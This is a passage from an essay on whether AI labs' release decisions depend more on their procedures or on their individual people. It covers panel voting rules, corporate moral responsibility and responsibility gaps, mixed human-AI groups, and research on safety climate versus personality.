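Researchers disagree about whether the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that the evidence did not yet establish it, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) disputed their conclusion in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Another team found no such factor in groups that communicated online by text. According to LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, the original factor reflects skill at working face to face. The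 members' own intelligence did not predict the online groups' performance either, so this result does little to support the individualist.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks. This is half the figure in the first study and accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Studies covering 491 of these groups did not control for members' own intelligence. In a separate analysis, the correlation between individual intelligence and group performance was just 0.06, but this was based on only five samples. As *High-performing teams* notes, Rowe and colleagues thought it premature to conclude that collective intelligence matters more than individual intelligence.

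More recent analyses by supporters of the idea are more favourable. In a study led by Christoph Riedl, the way groups collaborated was about twice as important as individual skill for predicting collective intelligence, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed data from 1,356 groups and found three related components (memory, attention and reasoning) rather than a single factor.

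A lab can use the finding that its members' intelligence only weakly predicts how well they will work together. The claim that some groups are good at everything is less certain. One review found a single factor in group performance only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, and deciding whether to release a model is not a well-structured task.

### People choose the rules

The individualist's earlier reply, that people choose the rules and go along with them, is stronger if the reviewers can change their own rule. Suppose they can choose the rule after learning how everyone judges the model. B and C want to hold the model back, so they will outvote A and choose a direct vote on release. The outcome is then what the majority already wanted. A rule can change the outcome only if people keep to it when they would prefer another.

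A lab's procedures depend on its people's willingness to follow them under pressure, so an assessor should ask who can change the voting rule and how quickly. But the same willingness leads to release under one voting rule and delay under another. The people who chose the rule may also have left years ago, or may have chosen it to save time, without thinking about split votes.

### Strategic votes

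A more ambitious reply is that people with firm preferences can vote strategically to get around a rule. If the panel votes condition by condition, B's honest vote that capabilities are below the threshold helps to release a model that B wants to hold. B can prevent this by voting against both conditions. Only A then votes that capabilities are below the threshold, so the panel holds the model, as it would after a direct vote. When reviewers care mainly about the final decision and can guess how the others will vote, their preferences determine the outcome and both rules produce the same decision.

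The political theorist Lars Moen argues against treating groups as agents by pointing out that strategic behaviour can lead a group to form false beliefs, which an observer can't explain without looking at the members. Suppose the panel adds a third condition, that staff are ready to monitor the released model. All three reviewers think the model's capabilities are below the threshold, but B doubts the safeguards and C doubts the monitoring. To make sure they stop the release, B and C vote no on all three conditions. The panel then officially finds that the model's capabilities are too dangerous, although no reviewer believes it, and the lab may spend months working on the wrong problem.

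Strategic voting is a serious difficulty for List and Pettit's account of group agency, but it doesn't make rules unimportant. It removes the difference between voting on conditions and voting on release, because B and C are a majority either way, but it can't remove the difference between a majority vote and a veto. If two reviewers want to release a model and the third objects, a majority rule releases it, while a veto blocks it however the two vote. The objection also works best for reviewers who are willing to misreport their beliefs, so the verdict of a more honest panel depends more on the rule.

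### Better reviewers

The individualist's simplest reply is that better people improve almost any procedure. In the earlier calculation, if each reviewer's accuracy on each condition rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the share of dangerous models released by majority vote falls from 2.3 to 0.7 per cent, and the share of safe models released rises from 90.5 to 97 per cent. Both kinds of error also fall under the other two rules. Switching between the rules in that table never reduces both, because the more cautious rules also block more safe models. A lab that wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore has good reason to look for better reviewers.

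But the more accurate panel isn't always safer. The less accurate panel with a veto releases about a tenth as many dangerous models as the more accurate panel with a majority vote. Some improvements in individuals also make almost no difference to the group. If the three reviewers with a shared blind spot halved their misses on every other kind of flaw, each one's overall miss rate would fall from 10 to 7.5 per cent, but about 5 per cent of flaws would still get past all three.

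## Responsibility for what an organisation does

Suppose a panel's voting rule leads it to release a model that most of its reviewers wanted to hold back, and the model does serious harm. The reviewers voted honestly, and whoever chose the rule may have left years ago. Some philosophers would say the lab itself deserves blame, beyond any that the people who work there deserve. Others think only people can deserve blame, so if nobody at the lab deserves any, there is none to assign.

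### Kinds of responsibility

A person is causally responsible for a harm if their conduct helped to bring it about. Moral responsibility requires more. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, imagine a toddler who fires a loaded gun, mistaking it for his toy, and kills a man. The toddler caused the death, but nobody would blame him. Legal responsibility is different from both. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it does even if nobody there was at fault, and courts treat companies as legal persons regardless of what philosophers think of their moral standing.

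Blame also differs from duty, because it concerns what someone has already done rather than what they should do next. A new head of testing is not to blame for mistakes the team made last year, but they have a duty to prevent more of them. Legal duties on AI developers, such as a duty to assess a model before release, also concern future actions.

The philosophical dispute is mainly about moral blame for past harm. It concerns reducibility in the sense of assessment, because the question is whether any blame would remain once we had judged every individual correctly.

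### French and Pettit on corporate agency

In the late 1970s the philosopher Peter French began to argue that companies are moral persons in their own right. His argument relies on what he calls a corporate internal decision structure. This consists of a chart of who holds which powers at each level and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. A manager might think a contract unwise but sign it because company policy favours such deals. For French, signing it is the company's act, done for the company's reasons rather than the manager's.

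According to Garrett (1989), French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane both held that some of a company's responsibility cannot be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. French took this as evidence that companies are full persons, while Werhane concluded only that they are secondary agents.

Critics object that people in companies often don't follow the official structure when they make decisions. A chief executive might approve a model's release by phone, even though the organisation chart assigns that decision to a committee. If the phone call counts as part of the structure, it is hard to see what wouldn't. If it doesn't, French would have to say that the company never released the model, although the public is already using it.

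Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) depends less on charts. Pettit asks what makes any agent, human or not, fit to bear responsibility, and gives three conditions:

1. The agent faces a significant choice, in which one option may be right and another wrong.
2. The agent can judge the options, and has access to the evidence this requires.
3. The agent has enough control to choose in the light of that judgement.

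Organisations clearly face significant choices. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that they can also meet conditions much like Pettit's other two. A company can have procedures for judging what is permissible, such as an ethics committee, and for acting on the result. Outsiders can then challenge its conduct with reasons and expect reasons in return, which makes the company what Pettit calls "conversable". List accepts that a company may be able to do this only because its members can, but he thinks this doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole responds to reasons.

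Control is the hardest condition to meet, because an organisation acts only through its members. Pettit compares the situation to a closed flask that breaks when the water inside boils. One molecule cracks the glass, but the heat of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, an employee controls whether to press the button that puts a model online, while the company's rules and incentives may have ensured that somebody would press it. The comparison suits cases where a colleague would have done the same, but not the case of a rogue engineer who releases a model against every rule, since the company did nothing to make that likely.

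### The responsibility-gap argument

Even if organisations can bear responsibility, we may not need to blame them as well as their members. The argument that we do runs as follows:

1. An organisation does serious harm.
2. Each member has an excuse or is only slightly to blame.
3. The harm calls for more blame than the members' shares add up to.
4. So the organisation bears the rest.

Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and sank, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety procedures were terrible. List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Yet after a long legal process, nobody bore as much responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for.

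A second example shows why members' shares of responsibility can be small. Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, points out that many of the people involved contributed only a little, worked under pressure from the system around them, or did not fully understand what was happening. He thinks only the British state was fully culpable for the catastrophe.

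The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone. A hurricane may do great damage for which no human is to blame, but as List says, that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. The argument needs a further premise, that the organisation is fit to bear blame, so it depends on Pettit's three conditions and can't replace them.

The third step is also open to dispute. Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a harm comes with a certain amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, likewise argues that individualist accounts leave no responsibility unassigned. We can hold people responsible for any culpable wrong they did, and a harm that involved no such wrong is a misfortune for which nobody is to blame.

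List replies that a company's harm, unlike a hurricane's, comes from the choices of an agent. He adopts the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which there is a responsibility gap only if we would have blamed a single person who had done the same thing. The ferry company seems to fit, since we would blame one person who ran a ferry that badly. But that person would have known everything the company's employees knew separately, and the employees may be excused partly because they didn't know what their colleagues knew or were doing. Comparing the company to one person therefore treats it as a single knower, which is what individualists deny.

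Pettit also argues that we should blame organisations because, if we never did, people could set up a company to do something harmful and arrange its work so that each of them had an excuse. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that anyone who did this would be to blame for setting up the company. That is a good answer to deliberate evasion, but it helps less when a harmful arrangement has developed over many years without anyone intending it.

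### Many hands and no hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, contrast this with Pettit's "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for something although none of its members is. Good records of who knew what can help an inquiry make progress on the first problem. If the second is real, even perfect records would not identify a responsible member in such cases, because there would be none.

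Braham and van Hees think philosophers have been too quick to see shortfalls in individual responsibility. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they work out more exactly when there is a responsibility void, meaning that nobody is responsible for an outcome. On their account, people who can plan and tell right from wrong are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They can be responsible even if they could not have prevented it. So if three reviewers all vote to release a harmful model, none of them can escape blame with the common excuse that the other two would have won the vote anyway.

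A responsibility gap may remain in the extreme form of the discursive dilemma, which Pettit relies on, where every member opposes the panel's verdict. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that each voter can then cite their consistent votes as a defence. Braham and van Hees reply that these voters could have avoided contributing to the verdict by voting strategically, so there is a gap only if strategic voting is wrong. A lab has good reason to consider it wrong, since strategic votes can make the panel's official findings false. But by insisting on honest votes, the lab would make possible a gap that Braham and van Hees think committees can usually avoid.

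A second kind of gap arises when everyone has good grounds for being certain that there is no danger, but they are wrong. Braham and van Hees consider this too peculiar to worry about in committees. It may be less peculiar in a lab whose reviewers all learned the same methods and share a blind spot, though a careful reviewer should rarely be certain that a model is harmless.

A third kind arises from failures of coordination. Two friends want to meet but forgot to agree on where. Each has to guess between a station and a café, and they guess differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible for this, because the other choice had no better chance of success. Two testing teams could fail in a similar way if two tests remain before a release, each team has time for only one, and neither can reach the other. Both may run the same test and miss a danger that the other test would have revealed.

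But an investigator can ask why the teams had no way to reach each other. The two friends forgot to choose a meeting place, and people can be to blame for forgetting. So even when nobody seems to be responsible at the moment of decision, someone may be responsible for creating the situation. If nobody had reason to foresee the problem, the responsibility gap remains.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a procedure can't avoid every difficulty of this sort. Besides voids, they consider fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, an economics department's hiring committee is tied three ways between Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Members who voted for Alice are responsible for hiring a social choice theorist, since voting for Charlie would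 have made that less likely, but not for hiring a man. Members who voted for Charlie are responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

Braham and van Hees prove that, for decisions with at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can exclude both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any of the outcomes. Under any other procedure, one or the other can occur, but the proof doesn't show how often. They would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator.

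A chief executive who decides every release alone will be easy to blame, but the lab loses the protection of other people's votes. If several people must agree to a release, an inquiry into a bad one may find one person responsible for accepting a weak test and another for ignoring a warning. Those involved may argue over who bears more of the blame, but there may still be no gap in responsibility.

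### The case that only people are responsible

The arguments about gaps leave open whether a company can be to blame for anything. Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, argues that it cannot. On his view, responsibility for an act belongs to the agent in whom it originates. That agent must have formed the intention to act, perhaps with others' help, and carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move, so its wrongful acts originate in the people who planned and carried them out, and those people are to blame.

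In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) adds that a core argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A crowd can fill a stadium although none of its members can, but nobody concludes that the crowd is an agent in addition to its members. Velasquez also argues that collectivists misunderstand "as-if" intentions, such as those we ascribe when we say a thermostat wants the room to be warm.

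The requirement that intention and movement belong to one agent looks too strict. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although another person's body carries it out. Velasquez could reply that hiring the killer is itself a bodily act. But then a single harm can originate in more than one agent, and we would need some other reason to exclude companies from responsibility, such as their lack of a mind.

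Velasquez's argument has another limit that matters more for safety, which is that he sets aside harms resulting from negligence or omissions when he states his principle. The ferry company's failures were largely of this kind, as are many of the failures one would fear at a lab, such as a test nobody ran or a warning nobody passed on. These failures can happen without anyone intending to leave the danger in place. An individualist can still ask who ought to have acted, but the answer depends on how the organisation divided up its duties and can't be derived from the rule about where an act originates.

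Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that even if companies have beliefs and intentions, a company has an excuse when its members are to blame for what it did, because it could only do what they made it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered. But the neuroscientist interferes from outside, whereas members who follow a company's procedures are part of how it makes decisions. Their role therefore doesn't excuse the company, just as the role of a person's own neurons doesn't excuse the person.

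The comparison does fit some cases. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine that a foreign government planted an agent inside the oil company BP, and that the agent caused an oil spill unrelated to BP's policies. BP would not be to blame, and they complain that theories of corporate responsibility can't explain why. They challenge defenders of these theories to describe a group that has an excuse for a bad act even though the attitudes behind the act aren't simply those of its members.

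Pettit's conditions suggest that a lab can have an excuse even when its panel's verdict differs from the reviewers' own opinions. Suppose a panel votes separately on each condition for release and officially favours a release that most of its reviewers oppose. An outside contractor has skilfully forged the test results, and no one at the lab knows. The lab then has an excuse, because it had no access to the evidence it needed. BP has a different excuse, because the planted agent worked around its procedures rather than through them.

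### Objections to punishing organisations

Even if a company can be to blame, it may be wrong to punish it. Bhargava and Velasquez collect several moral objections to doing so.

They point out that punishing a company harms innocent people. Cleaners have nothing to do with a company's crimes, but a heavy fine may cost them their jobs, and customers and shareholders may pay as well. John Hasnas, a critic of corporate responsibility whom they cite, concedes that threatening a whole group can make its members police one another, but objects that this is unjust collective punishment.

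Imprisoning a parent also hurts innocent children, but this comparison shows only that the problem is common. Defenders would do better to choose measures that aim at repair. List mentions restricting a company's operating permissions as well as taking its assets, and suggests requiring powerful organisations to hold funds or insurance in advance so that they can compensate victims. A regulator could stop a lab from releasing models until it fixed its review process. Shareholders would still lose money, but they chose to invest in the business, and the restriction would end once the lab fixed the process. The staff have a stronger complaint, since few of them chose the process.

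Another objection is that the people who did wrong may escape punishment if prosecutors pursue the company. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Such a large payment might reduce the pressure to find out which employees did what.

However, we can blame an organisation and still blame its members. List holds that members are responsible so far as they knowingly carried out the act, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. In arguing against responsibility gaps, Bhargava and Velasquez rely on the view that a harm has no fixed amount of blame attached. If so, blaming the company need not reduce the blame its managers deserve. There is a danger that prosecutors will settle for the easier target, but that is a reason to prosecute both.

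Bhargava and Velasquez also object that a penalty on the company may not deter the individuals who would do the next wrong, because it does not fall on them. Pettit expects it to deter them indirectly, since shareholders who lose money have a reason to impose checks on the board and management, and people in similar companies learn that they could be next. D. J. Levinson goes further and argues for sanctioning all members of a group to motivate them to identify the guilty ones, an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes with disapproval.

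Whether Pettit is right depends on who holds power in the company. If a founder controls most of the votes, the other shareholders can lose a great deal without being able to change anything. Levinson's proposal could also make a lab less safe, because employees who expect to suffer for one another's mistakes have a reason to hide those mistakes from outsiders.

A last worry is that if we treat a company as a person, we may come to think it acceptable to sacrifice its members' interests for the company's. List's position doesn't commit him to that view. He defends only limited rights for companies, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, because he thinks they need these to do their work.

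### Groups of people and AI systems

The discussion so far has assumed that every member of the organisation is human. List argues that group agents and AI systems have much in common. He defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. Firms and AI systems can each meet this definition, and he suggests thinking of a group agent as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. Responsibility gaps can then arise with AI as well, since a system may do harm even though its developers, owners and operators all took proper care.

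List proposes similar rules for organisations and AI systems. Regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to bear responsibility. Regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in such settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or their legal representatives take it on in full.

Bhargava and Velasquez reject the comparison between companies and AI systems because companies act through people, whereas AI systems, once running, do not. They imagine a racist programmer who writes software for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs, while the software goes on discriminating. If every member of a racist group reformed, they argue, the members would begin to remove its racist policies. That seems too hopeful, because members can apply an unfair rule for years without noticing its effects,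 as Macpherson's criticism of "colour-blind" police routines suggests. A company's rule, like the programmer's software, can therefore stay in force after the attitudes of the people who wrote it have changed.

Storrs-Fox considers organisations in which AI agents work alongside people as engineers, managers or quality inspectors. He assumes that an agent is culpable only if it can grasp moral matters. We may be annoyed with a dog that dirties the carpet, but we don't think it guilty. Many philosophers hold that AI systems lack this ability too. A company can get it from its human members, even if AI agents have replaced some of them.

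Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. Having people with a conscience elsewhere in the company is not enough. Suppose that AI agents at a lab test a model, write the safety report and release the model, while the human staff handle contracts and pay. Many of the staff have a conscience, but none of them can apply it to the release. On Storrs-Fox's view, the lab might not be culpable for what follows, however bad it is.

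Storrs-Fox doubts that the human employees can be blamed as a smaller group of their own. He argues that they may not form an agent, any more than a company's left-handed employees do, because they coordinate only as parts of the larger organisation. Where people hold the right positions, he thinks a mixed group of humans and AI agents can close gaps in responsibility that an AI agent acting alone would leave open, since the group can answer for what the AI agent does as its member. He concludes that we will often have reason to require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only within such groups.

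List would not insist on people, since he allows that an organisation could respond to moral reasons in several ways, perhaps including through AI systems that were themselves moral agents. On either view, counting a lab's conscientious employees cannot settle whether the lab can answer for a release. For example, a person who has to approve five hundred AI-written reports in an afternoon formally holds the right position, but can hardly exercise much judgement on any of them.

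### If there is no group agent to blame

Even if Velasquez is right that organisations are never to blame for anything, their procedures are just as important. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that treating companies as moral agents is a mistake that has made corporate social responsibility ineffective, and suggests pursuing the same aims through politics. On such a view, a regulator can require a lab to change how it approves releases without first deciding whether the lab is to blame.

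*Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) recommends that when we can't establish whether a group is responsible for a particular harm, we ask whether it is responsible in the sense in which we call a person responsible, which means looking at how it usually behaves. The approach is meant especially for groups too disorganised to share intentions. Individualists may object that this only moves the dispute from blame to virtue, but they could accept the question as one about whether the group's arrangements tend to prevent harm.

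An individualist can also say whose job it is to improve those arrangements. Perhaps nobody was to blame when the two testing teams ran the same test and missed a danger. But the manager who reads about it afterwards knows that the teams need a way to divide the work, and she will be to blame if she does nothing and it happens again.

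## Safety climate and individual personality compared

A manager can try to prevent accidents by choosing people more carefully or by changing the conditions they work in. Psychologists have studied both approaches for about a century, mostly in factories, mines and hospitals. Their findings bear on the individualist's claim that rules rarely have an effect of their own, because people of good character nearly always adopt good rules and follow them.

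### Culture, climate and attitude

An organisation's safety culture includes assumptions that its people may share without noticing, so researchers usually need long observation and interviews to study it. Safety climate is narrower. It is employees' current perceptions of safety policy and practice, which a short questionnaire can measure. For example, an engineering firm's culture might include the unspoken belief that good engineers don't need checklists. A climate survey would pick up only some of the effects of that belief, such as employees reporting that managers never ask about the checklists. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, as Beus, Payne and colleagues point out in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010).

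Climate also differs from an employee's own attitude to safety. Henning and colleagues, in *The influence of individual differences on organizational safety attitudes*, include personal commitment and a sense of responsibility under attitudes, while climate concerns what the organisation does and whether it puts safety before productivity. Employees can describe the climate accurately whatever their own attitude. A reckless welder, for example, can truthfully report that his foreman stops any job without guard rails. So although researchers calculate a group's climate by averaging its members' answers, the average doesn't measure how careful those members are.

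### From questionnaires to a group score

A typical safety climate questionnaire asks employees how far they agree, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "My co-workers are committed to safety improvement". Other items cover managers, training, or pressure to work fast. A person's average rating is their individual climate score. The average across a team counts as the team's climate only if its members' scores are similar enough.

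The usual measure of agreement, *r*wg, compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

*r*wg = 1 − (variance of the team's answers ÷ variance of random answers)

On a five-point scale, random answers have a variance of 2. Suppose the five members of one team answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and those of another answer 2, 3, 5, 5 and 5. Both teams average 4. The first team's answers have a variance of 0.5, so its *r*wg is 0.75. The second team's have a variance of 2, so its *r*wg is 0, and its average doesn't describe a view its members share. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, accepted averages as measures of group climate if the original researchers had shown acceptable agreement, such as an *r*wg of 0.70 or higher.

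Agreement within a team doesn't show that the climate is specific to that team, because everyone in the company might give the same answers. Researchers therefore also calculate an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between teams. If it is zero, knowing which team someone works in doesn't help predict their answers.

Some published studies average safety climate scores across team members who agree only weakly. Xu, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Team Conscientiousness, Team Safety Climate, and Individual Safety Performance*, averaged scores within 70 hospital teams, with a mean *r*wg of 0.54 and an intraclass correlation of 0.07. With six or seven respondents per team on average, that intraclass correlation implies that only about a third of the variation between team averages reflects real differences between teams, and the rest depends on which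 members answered.

Christian and colleagues suggest that people can agree only if there is something definite in their surroundings to perceive. That explanation is often plausible, but a team might also agree closely because its manager hired people who think alike, or because colleagues repeat one another's opinions.

Safety climate can vary considerably within one company. In *A multilevel model of safety climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) studied 401 work groups in 36 factories. A factory's overall climate was related to safe behaviour only through the climate of each group, and groups in the same factory differed because supervisors applied its procedures differently. Supervisors must use judgement because written procedures can't cover every situation and they conflict when workers have to be both fast and careful. An AI lab could likewise have a good company-wide average even if the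 supervisor of one testing team always puts the launch date first.

### Accident-prone workers

The earliest accident researchers looked for people who were likely to cause accidents. In 1919 the statisticians Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods examined records from British munitions factories and found that a few workers had many more accidents than the rest. Other researchers soon called such workers accident-prone, and it seemed that employers could prevent accidents by not hiring them.

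But some workers will have several accidents even if everyone is equally careful and does equally dangerous work. Suppose 100 such workers average one accident each per year, and the accidents are independent. By chance alone, about 37 workers will have no accidents, 37 will have one, 18 will have two, and 8 will have three or more. Those eight will account for about 26 of the 100 accidents. A manager who replaced them with equally careful people should expect just as many accidents the following year.

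Accident records are a poor guide to which workers are accident-prone, even if some really are. Suppose that ten workers in a group of 100 average three accidents a year and the other 90 average one. In a typical year, about 13 workers will have three or more accidents, and about seven of them will be ordinary workers who were unlucky. About four of the ten accident-prone workers will have fewer than three accidents and won't be noticed. Repeated accidents may also be due to the job, since whoever operates the most dangerous machine will probably have more of them, whatever their personality.

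Some people do seem to be accident-prone. In *Accident proneness, does it exist?*, Visser, Pijl and colleagues (2007) identified 79 articles with data on accident rates. When they combined studies of the general population, they found more people with repeated accidents than chance would produce. However, they could not say how common accident-proneness was, because researchers had defined accidents and proneness in so many ways.

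Trying to identify accident-prone people may still not be worth the effort. In the 1970s, Cameron noted in *Accident proneness* that reviewers over the previous twenty years or so had all concluded that accident-prone people contributed little to the total number of accidents, and that better machines and safety equipment did more good than trying to find them. A book published shortly before had argued at length for finding such people, but Cameron thought its arguments were not well founded.

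### Predicting safe behaviour and accidents

Later researchers measured personality with questionnaires instead of inferring it from accident records. Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies to compare personality with climate. They looked separately at safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment or warning colleagues about hazards, and at accidents and injuries. The table gives their average correlations, corrected for measurement error, with the number of studies in brackets. A negative figure in the last column means fewer accidents.

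| Factor | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 (9) | −0.11 (3), not significant |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 (5) | Too few studies |
| Group safety climate | 0.51 (10) | −0.39 (13) |
| Individual climate score | 0.49 (31) | −0.14 (27) |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 (9) | −0.26 (4) |
| Risk-taking | −0.28 (4) | 0.20 (3), not significant |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 (5) | −0.26 (4) |

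The two best predictors of safe behaviour, knowledge and motivation, are facts about individuals. But they are not simply traits that people bring to the job, since workers learn much of their safety knowledge from their employer's training. Christian and colleagues also built a statistical model in which climate and conscientiousness affect behaviour through knowledge and motivation. Climate had a total effect of 0.33 on safe behaviour, compared with 0.09 for conscientiousness. Both climate and conscientiousness were scored for individuals, so averaging over groups can't explain the difference. The figure for conscientiousness is uncertain, however, because they had to estimate its links to knowledge and motivation from research on other topics.

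Group climate had the strongest correlation with accidents, at −0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents between groups. Conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between people. But the conscientiousness figure comes from only four studies of 852 people, and the margins of error overlap (−0.48 to −0.29 for group climate, −0.40 to −0.11 for conscientiousness). Among individuals, conscientiousness predicts accidents better than climate perceptions do.

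The meta-analysis *Contrasting perceptual, attitudinal and dispositional approaches to accident involvement* also compared individuals, and none of its measures was strongly related to accidents. Employees' perceptions of safety predicted accidents better than their attitudes did, but agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, predicted them better than either.

Climate was the better predictor when the outcome was behaviour. Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, found that climate perceptions accounted for most of the explained variance in safety-related behaviour, though agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism also contributed a substantial share. Explained variance includes only the differences in people's behaviour that all these factors together can predict. If they predicted 30 per cent of the variation,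 climate might account for 20 points and personality for 10, and the remaining 70 per cent would be due to something else.

Of the personality traits, agreeableness explained the most variance. This finding may not carry over to an AI lab. Agreeableness makes a factory worker careful not to hurt colleagues, but it might make a reviewer reluctant to delay a launch that everyone else wants.

### What averaging does to a correlation

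The correlation between climate and accidents is −0.14 for individuals and −0.39 for groups. Averaging could produce such a gap even if the group influences each member only slightly. Suppose that good conditions in a team raise its members' climate scores and reduce their injuries, and account for a tenth of the variation between people in each measure. Suppose also that nothing else connects the scores with the injuries. The correlation between individuals is then only −0.10, because personal differences and luck obscure the team's influence. Averaging both measures over teams of ten cancels out most of the personal differences and luck, so the correlation becomes −0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/10), or about −0.53, even though the team's influence on each member is the same.

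But if people were assigned to teams at random, the correlation between team averages would be about the same as the correlation between individuals. The larger correlation for real teams therefore suggests that their members share something connected with both their answers and their accidents. It could be the climate, but also a similar temperament or the danger of the work. A roofing crew may give lower safety scores than office staff simply because roofs are dangerous.

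Some questionnaires make this problem worse by asking about danger directly. Beus, Payne and colleagues had experts check 29 climate questionnaires for items that didn't measure climate. Half of the questionnaires with such items asked about the risks of the job itself. Studies whose questionnaires had more irrelevant items tended to find stronger links between past injuries and climate, so part of the apparent effect of climate may be an effect of hazardous work.

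Accidents are also rare, which keeps correlations low for individuals. In *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, a paper about a questionnaire for drivers, De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015) used computer simulations to show that correlations with rare events are bound to be small. In most workplaces, careful and careless employees alike will usually get through the year without an injury, but a whole group has more injuries to compare. Beus, Payne and colleagues think shared climate is the main reason for the stronger results at group level, but admit they can't rule out the larger number of injuries as the explanation. Rarity also weakens the results for individual conscientiousness, so it is unfair to compare them with results for group climate.

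In 30 of the 31 studies that linked individual climate scores to behaviour, employees rated their own behaviour, so someone who tends to give favourable answers could have done so on both questionnaires. This bias is less of a concern in the studies of group climate and accidents, where Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 in the 11 studies that used medical or official records and −0.21 in the two that relied on employees' reports.

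Official injury records are also incomplete. Beus, Payne and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that U.S. workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment. If workers are most afraid in the worst safety climates, official records will make those workplaces look safer than they are, and studies that use them will underestimate the importance of climate.

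### Cause and effect

Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined collected data over time. In other research, employees were often surveyed about safety climate after the injuries that the climate was supposed to explain. Employees who have seen a colleague get hurt may well conclude that their managers don't care about safety, so injuries could cause a bad climate as well as result from one.

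Beus, Payne and colleagues examined whether injuries affect safety climate or climate affects injuries. At group level, past injuries predicted climate with a correlation of −0.29, and climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24. The difference is small and the figures come from only ten and eleven samples, so influence probably runs both ways. Employees' belief that managers were committed to safety predicted later injuries better than overall climate did, with a correlation of −0.30, while past injuries predicted that belief at only −0.22. Climate scores predicted injuries less well over longer periods, perhaps because the climate had changed.

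Experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect. In a 2002 experiment with groups of maintenance workers, reported by the psychologist Dov Zohar, some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked with their workers about safety. These supervisors began talking about safety more often, their groups' climate scores improved, and minor injuries fell. The company achieved this by changing how supervisors behaved, without selecting safer workers.

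An individualist could correctly reply that the supervisors' behaviour is a fact about individuals. But no test of their character before the experiment would have revealed it, because the behaviour changed when the company began to measure it and give them feedback. The result fits role-based individualism, the view that what matters is the attitudes people hold as members, much better than the view that only portable traits matter.

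### Where climate comes from

The individualist can also argue that climate is largely a product of personality. Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations come to consist of similar people, because people apply to workplaces that suit them, managers hire those who fit in, and those who don't fit tend to leave. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could affect safety if thrill-seekers gather in dangerous jobs and make risky decisions seem normal. The climate would then predict accidents, but the workers' personalities would have helped to produce that climate.

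Xu and colleagues tested part of this idea in a Chinese hospital. They surveyed 451 employees three times, about a month apart, measuring conscientiousness first, then climate, and finally safe behaviour. Teams with more conscientious members had a better climate a month later (correlation 0.35). The score of a team's least conscientious member also predicted its climate (0.23), but that of its most conscientious member did not (0.03). Beus, Muñoz and Arthur (2015), in *Personality as a multilevel predictor of climate*, had found similar links between climate and two other traits, emotional stability and the belief that one controls events.

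These results support the individualist's account of where climate comes from. They also suggest that one careless colleague can harm a team's climate more than one exemplary colleague can improve it. If so, a lab should be wary of expecting a single scrupulous tester to raise everyone else's standards. However, a newcomer might have more influence on a new team than on an established hospital ward.

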